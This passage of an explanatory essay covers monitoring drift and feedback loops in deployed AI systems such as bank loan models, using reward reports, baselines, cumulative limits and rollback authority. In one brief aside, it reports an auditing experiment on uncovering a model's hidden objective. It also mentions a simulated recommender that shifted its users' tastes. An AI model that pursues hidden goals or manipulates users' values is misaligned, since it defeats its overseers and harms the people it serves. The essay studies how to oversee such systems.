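Someone who checks only one of these categories can miss a feedback loop. With the self-fulfilling interest rate, the person checking functionality finds that the predictions match the defaults. The person studying large-scale impacts finds more borrowers in trouble and may blame the economy. Only someone who has both findings is likely to suspect that the bank's predictions helped cause the defaults.

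### Why drift is hard to track

Workshop participants asked whether anyone had established performance baselines. They also wanted thresholds for how far a system could deviate before someone had to review it. A bank that kept no baseline at approval can't easily create one later, because each retraining replaces the version it would need to measure.

Another obstacle is the lack of reliable outcomes to compare predictions with. Rao and colleagues quote researchers who describe such outcomes as often delayed, costly or unavailable. Long-term tracking also needs extra logging and a longer period of observation. To compare today's model with one from five years ago, a bank has to keep the old model, the software that runs it and enough documentation for new staff to understand it.

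Logs are often spread across systems. A supplier might hold the loan model's scores, while the bank stores the officers' decisions, the interest rates and the repayments in three separate databases. Unless the same case number appears in all four places, nobody can trace a high risk score to a high interest rate and then to a default.

Rao and colleagues also list a lack of research on feedback loops between people and AI, which one participant said "we're not thinking about enough". But most of the remarks under that heading are about using customers' comments to improve a model, or comparing tests before and after release. Two questions elsewhere are closer to the problem of drift. One participant asked how to document how users change their behaviour because of a system. Another asked what happens to the monitoring of drift when operators act quickly on what they find, as the doctors do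 in the sepsis ward.

### A document that changes with the system

Developers often describe a model once, at release, in a short document called a model card, which covers the model's intended uses, test results and limitations. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) instead proposes a "living document" that the designers revisit for as long as the system is in use. The name "reward report" comes from reinforcement learning, but the format also suits ordinary models that an organisation keeps retraining.

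A reward report has six sections. The last column of the table gives invented entries for Facebook's 2018 change to its News Feed.

| Section | What the designers record | Possible entry for Facebook |
|---|---|---|
| System details | Who runs the system, from when, and whom to contact | Facebook, from January 2018 |
| Optimisation intent | The aim, the measures that the system pursues, and other measures for oversight | Aim: more connection between people. Measure pursued: points for comments, reshares and likes. Oversight measure: surveys of users |
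| Institutional interface | Whom the system affects and how they can contest it | Users, publishers and political parties |
| Implementation | Data, retraining, and influences left outside the model | The model doesn't predict how publishers will respond to the ranking |
| Evaluation | Test results and how far they apply to real use | A test on a few users can't show how publishers will respond |
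| System maintenance | When to revisit the report, what triggers an early review, and a log of changes | Review early if more users say that their feeds have got worse |

Oversight benefits particularly from measures separate from the one the system optimizes. Facebook could learn from its surveys, but not from the points themselves, whether the points were a good target. If Facebook had written down in advance that worse survey results would trigger a review, its managers would have found it harder to use the points to decide whether a remedy was acceptable.

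Gilbert and colleagues argue that writing a new model card for each version would leave out why the designers chose a method, what they expected of it and what evidence would prove them wrong. Customers may also keep using the same software interface while the developer changes the model behind it. In a reward report, a changelog records each update, the reason for it and what the designers learned from earlier updates.

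The designers also record how the world responds to the system. Gilbert and colleagues call this "exogenous feedback", although Fybish and Susnjak would call the resulting change endogenous, because the system causes it. Gilbert and colleagues think designers can't foresee all such responses, so they have to revisit their assumptions after deployment.

There is little evidence that reward reports work. Gilbert and colleagues wrote examples for a Meta chatbot called BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, the MovieLens film site and a traffic control project. They prepared the BlenderBot report with help from Meta's team and used it to raise questions such as how often Meta would retrain the model, which outputs would make the designers take it offline and who could veto its operation. These examples show that the format suits very different systems, but they don't show that a company using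 it would notice drift sooner. *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports* (2022) proposes making the reports part of certification, but that proposal isn't evidence that they work.

Unlike a fixed document, a living document can also hide drift if a team rewrites the stated aim whenever the system changes, because the latest edition will always match the system. The changelog protects against this only if nobody can alter old entries and reviewers keep checking the system against the original aim.

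### Six parts of a tracking scheme

Combining a reward report with the monitoring methods described earlier gives a six-part scheme, which is a proposal and not an established standard. None of the parts is enough without the others.

| Part | What the bank would do | What this part can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Record the model's purpose, permitted uses, intended effects, data and behaviour at approval | Any later change |
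| Versions | Keep every model, its training data, and the settings and software around it | Changes in how people use the scores |
| Fixed cases | Run each version on the same 1,000 old applications | Changes in the applicants or in their outcomes |
| Limits | Cap the change per update and the total change since approval | Harm from a model that hasn't changed |
| Outcome checks | Compare results with and without the model's influence, where a holdout group is acceptable | Effects on people outside the bank's records |
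| Authority to roll back | Name someone who can stop the model or restore an old version | Damage that the model has already done |

The version record should cover more than the model, because changes elsewhere can affect the model's results. *Identifying and understanding significant change due to drift when assessing AI models* (Rotalinti, Ordish and colleagues, 2026), which presents the views of an expert group hosted by the British medicines regulator, cites a study of an AI system for breast cancer screening. After a software update to a hospital's mammography equipment altered the images, the share of women the system would have recalled for further tests tripled, even though the AI model had not changed.

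Running that model on a fixed set of old images would not have revealed the problem, because those images predated the equipment update. A jump in the recall rate would have shown that something had changed, and a dated record of equipment updates would have pointed to the cause.

A particular person has to have the authority to roll back the model. Workshop participants asked Rao and colleagues who was responsible for resolving incidents and who could act when monitoring found a problem. The bank's model team may know most about the fault, but it may have a target that depends on keeping the model running. A senior risk officer who can suspend the model without that team's consent would be a better choice.

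Restoring an old version is easiest when the operator catches the fault early, as OpenAI did when it withdrew the GPT-4o update within days. It becomes less useful as the effects build up. If a loan model has pushed people into default for two years, restoring the original doesn't repair their credit records, and the original will rate them as riskier because of those records. A developer that has published a model's weights can't recall them.

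### Twelve updates of 2%

Suppose the bank allows a new version if its average predicted risk of default, on the fixed file of applications, is within 2% of the previous version's. The approved model gives an average risk of 10%. Each month the program refits the model, and each new version is 2% higher than the last, so all twelve versions pass. After a year the average is

10% × 1.02¹² = 12.7%

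The predicted risk has risen by about 27% in relative terms, although no single update broke the limit. If the bank had also capped the total change at 10%, the fifth update would have exceeded the cap, because 1.02⁵ is 1.104.

The size of the total change also helps distinguish steady drift from random variation. If each update were equally likely to raise or lower the average by 2%, the changes would partly cancel, and the typical total after twelve updates would be about 7%. With monthly updates, all twelve in a year would move in the same direction by chance only about once in 2,000 years. A limit on the total therefore needs some room for ordinary variation, but it doesn't need to be twelve times the limit for one update.

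Common monitoring software doesn't necessarily measure a system's total drift from the approved model. Ferrario and Hatherley (2026), in *Update Opacity*, note that operators often compare new data with the training data of the model currently in use. Each retraining then changes the baseline, so the comparison no longer shows the distance from the approved model.

Alarms that adapt to recent conditions can have the same problem. Researchers recommend them because fixed thresholds often work poorly where conditions keep changing. But suppose an alarm sounds when this month's average risk is more than 5% above the mean of the previous three months. If risk rises 2% a month, the gap is always about 4%, so the alarm stays silent however long the rise continues. The bank can keep such an alarm to detect sudden faults if it also measures the distance from the original baseline.

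An average can hide changes too. If a new version refuses 50 applicants from the fixed file whom the original accepted, and accepts 50 whom the original refused, the acceptance rate stays the same while 100 decisions change. The bank should therefore also count changed decisions, both overall and separately for groups such as young or self-employed applicants.

Ferrario and Hatherley suggest sorting a system's measurements into a few levels, so that small fluctuations don't lead to constant reviews. In their example, a system stays at the highest level while its accuracy is above 0.9. But accuracy could fall from 0.99 to 0.91 without a change of level, and the system would then make nine times as many errors. So they also want operators to tell users about changes within a level that affect how much people should rely on the system.

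Crossing a limit should start a review, not automatically reverse the change. Rotalinti and colleagues recommend judging drift by its speed, size, cause and impact, but the total limit covers only size. A 10% rise in predicted risk may be right in a recession, in which case the bank would keep the new model. If the bank's own interest rates caused the rise, it would change how it sets rates. If a faulty income field caused it, the bank would repair the data.

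### Who can see enough of the loop?

None of the people involved normally has all the information that this review requires.

| Who | What they can usually see | What they usually lack |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Training data, versions and test results | How customers use the outputs, and what happens afterwards |
| Deployer, such as a bank or hospital | Decisions and some outcomes | The inside of a supplier's model, and data from other organisations |
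| Auditor | What the operator provides, often on one occasion | Continuous access and a full history |
| Regulator | Records from several operators, where the law allows it to demand them | Daily detail and enough technical staff |
| Affected people | What happened to them, including effects nobody recorded | Their scores, and how other people fared |

Rao and colleagues cite a finding that developers of general-purpose models don't know how people use those models unless a customer collects and shares that information. Customers have reasons not to, since their logs may contain personal data and the results could embarrass them or expose them to lawsuits.

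Auditors depend on what the operator lets them see. In one experiment that Rao and colleagues describe, several teams tried to discover a model's hidden objective, and the team without access to the training data failed. Participants also observed that outside evaluations are often one-off. An auditor can check a model's accuracy in one visit, but needs at least two versions of the model to measure how far it has drifted.

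People who use a system every day may notice a change without understanding it. *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making* (Hatherley, 2025) introduced the term "update opacity" for this problem, in which expert users can't tell why a new version gives a different output for the same input. A doctor who has learned over two years when to distrust a model may apply the same habits to a version with different faults.

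People affected by a system often know about harm first, but their reports are a poor measure of its extent. Participants warned that automatic surveys mostly attract unhappy users, and many people don't complain because it takes too much effort or they don't know they can. Some harm also can't be detected from a single case. If a loan model wrongly refuses 120 applicants out of 1,000, each sees only their own refusal and can't tell from it alone that it was wrong.

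These gaps suggest dividing the work. The deployer should keep the main record, because it can connect decisions with outcomes. The developer should supply dated versions, notice of changes and a way to run old models. An auditor could hold a second set of test cases that the developer never sees, so that nobody can tune the model to pass them. The regulator is the only one of the five that can combine records from competing banks. It may need only monthly counts of applications, refusals and defaults in each score range, which would reveal less about individuals and customers than full logs.

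Affected people need a way to start an inquiry without having to prove the fault themselves. Gilbert and colleagues include this among their triggers for revisiting a reward report, and give the example of a defined group with the power to demand an audit. For the loan model, such a group might include a debt advice charity, which sees many refused applicants and could notice a pattern that no single applicant could see.

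### Is the original design the right standard?

The scheme measures distance from a design that may have been wrong, or that people may no longer accept. Suppose a bank approved a model that treats a career break as a sign of risk. Ten years later, its managers decide that this unfairly penalises parents who stayed at home with young children, and they remove the feature. The new model decides many cases in the fixed file differently, so it looks like a large departure from the design, while a model that still penalised parents would pass every test.

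Delacroix (2022), in *Diachronic interpretability and machine learning systems*, argues that ethically and legally significant practices depend on people continually restating and debating conflicting values. She wants systems whose outputs people can contest both today and in five years, through features she calls "ensemble contestability". If overseers treated every departure from the design as a fault, they would be favouring the values of the people who approved the system over those of everyone who came later.

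This is a good reason not to enforce the original design forever, but the baseline is still useful. The bank's managers can defend their decision about career breaks because they know what the old model did and can show what they changed. Without a baseline, they couldn't distinguish that decision from a change nobody made on purpose.

Overseers also can't simply replace the original design with whatever people want now, because technology can influence what people value. *Understanding technology-induced value change* (van de Poel, 2022) gives the example of explainability, which people came to value in response to machine learning that they couldn't understand. That change seems reasonable, but the simulated recommender that moved its users towards tastes that were easier to satisfy is more troubling, because users with the new tastes would approve of it. Users' approval after years with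 a system is therefore weak evidence that its drift was acceptable. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes in values nor prevent legitimate ones.

A related dispute is whether designers should welcome a model's influence on the world. Fybish and Susnjak summarise two positions described by the philosopher Donal Khosrowi. On the appraisal view, influence can be good, and evaluators should take it into account. On the mitigation view, designers should predict how people will react and adjust the model to counteract the effect. Khosrowi finds neither satisfactory, because the appraisal view may let values shape models in ways that make them less credible, and the mitigation view may give up real benefits.

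*Performative Prediction on Games and Mechanism Design* (2024) illustrates the appraisal view with a pandemic forecast that leads to fewer deaths. Crediting the forecast for this requires weighing public health against individual freedom, which is a moral judgement. But the paper argues that pursuing accuracy alone isn't neutral either, and that in its model doing so can harm the people whose behaviour is being predicted.

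In *Austinian model evaluation*, van Basshuysen (2023) argues that a model's purpose can include changing what it models. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* (2026) mentions systems that score police officers for their risk of being involved in adverse events, so that they and their supervisors will change their behaviour. If such a system worked perfectly, its predictions would often fail to come true. *Performative Paternalism* relays the opposing argument that scientists who deliberately use models to influence people impose their own values while seeming only to follow the science, and so threaten democratic decisions.

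That objection is much stronger when the influence is secret. Doctors who use the sepsis model know that its warnings are meant to prevent the outcome it predicts. Someone who exaggerates a pandemic forecast to frighten people into staying at home keeps them from weighing the risk for themselves. So the baseline should state the intended effects as well as the intended predictions. The appraisal view then suits the sepsis warnings, which are meant to change the outcome, and the mitigation view suits a forecast that a hospital uses only to decide how many beds it will need.

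*Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* argues that the baseline should be an organisation's current practice, because nobody can observe what would have happened without a model once it is in use. That reasoning is too pessimistic where a holdout group is possible. Current practice is also a risky baseline after several years, because it will already include the model's influence.

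### Who should approve a departure?

Who approves an update should depend on what it changes. If the update stays within both limits and the purpose is the same, the model team can approve it and record the reason. If it exceeds a limit but serves the same purpose, the decision should go to people who didn't build the model and don't benefit from its targets. The regulator should also take part where the law requires a new assessment.

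Whether to change a system's purpose, its intended effects or who bears its burdens is not mainly a technical question. *Machine Learning as Performative Materialist Practice* describes choosing a system's objective as its stakeholders' responsibility, and calls it political to decide whose desired effects count. For a police forecast, this suggests that an elected body should decide. For a hospital model, it could be the hospital's board, after hearing from doctors and patients. Stakeholders won't always agree. For example, borrowers who repay may want low interest rates, while refused applicants want the bank to take more risks. Someone still has to decide, and should have to answer to both groups.

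Whoever asks for approval should state in writing how the new version differs from the original, why the change is better, who may lose from it and what evidence would lead to its reversal. The approval should expire on a fixed date, so that the reviewers have to look at that evidence. The reviewers also need to tell the people who use the outputs about some of the changes. A loan officer needs to know that the new version refuses more self-employed applicants but, as Ferrario and Hatherley point out, gains nothing from hearing that retraining shifted the model's weights.

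Often nobody will discover a departure from the design until after it has happened. Reviewers should then ask whether they would have approved the change if someone had proposed it openly. Otherwise, a change could become acceptable just by going unnoticed for long enough. While they decide, the operator should normally return to the last approved version, unless that version is now more dangerous than the current one.

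When reviewers approve a departure, it becomes the new baseline, but the original design should stay on file. If the bank measured its limits only from the latest baseline, four approved departures of 10% could compound to 46%. Each review panel should therefore see how far the system has moved from both the original design and the last approved one.
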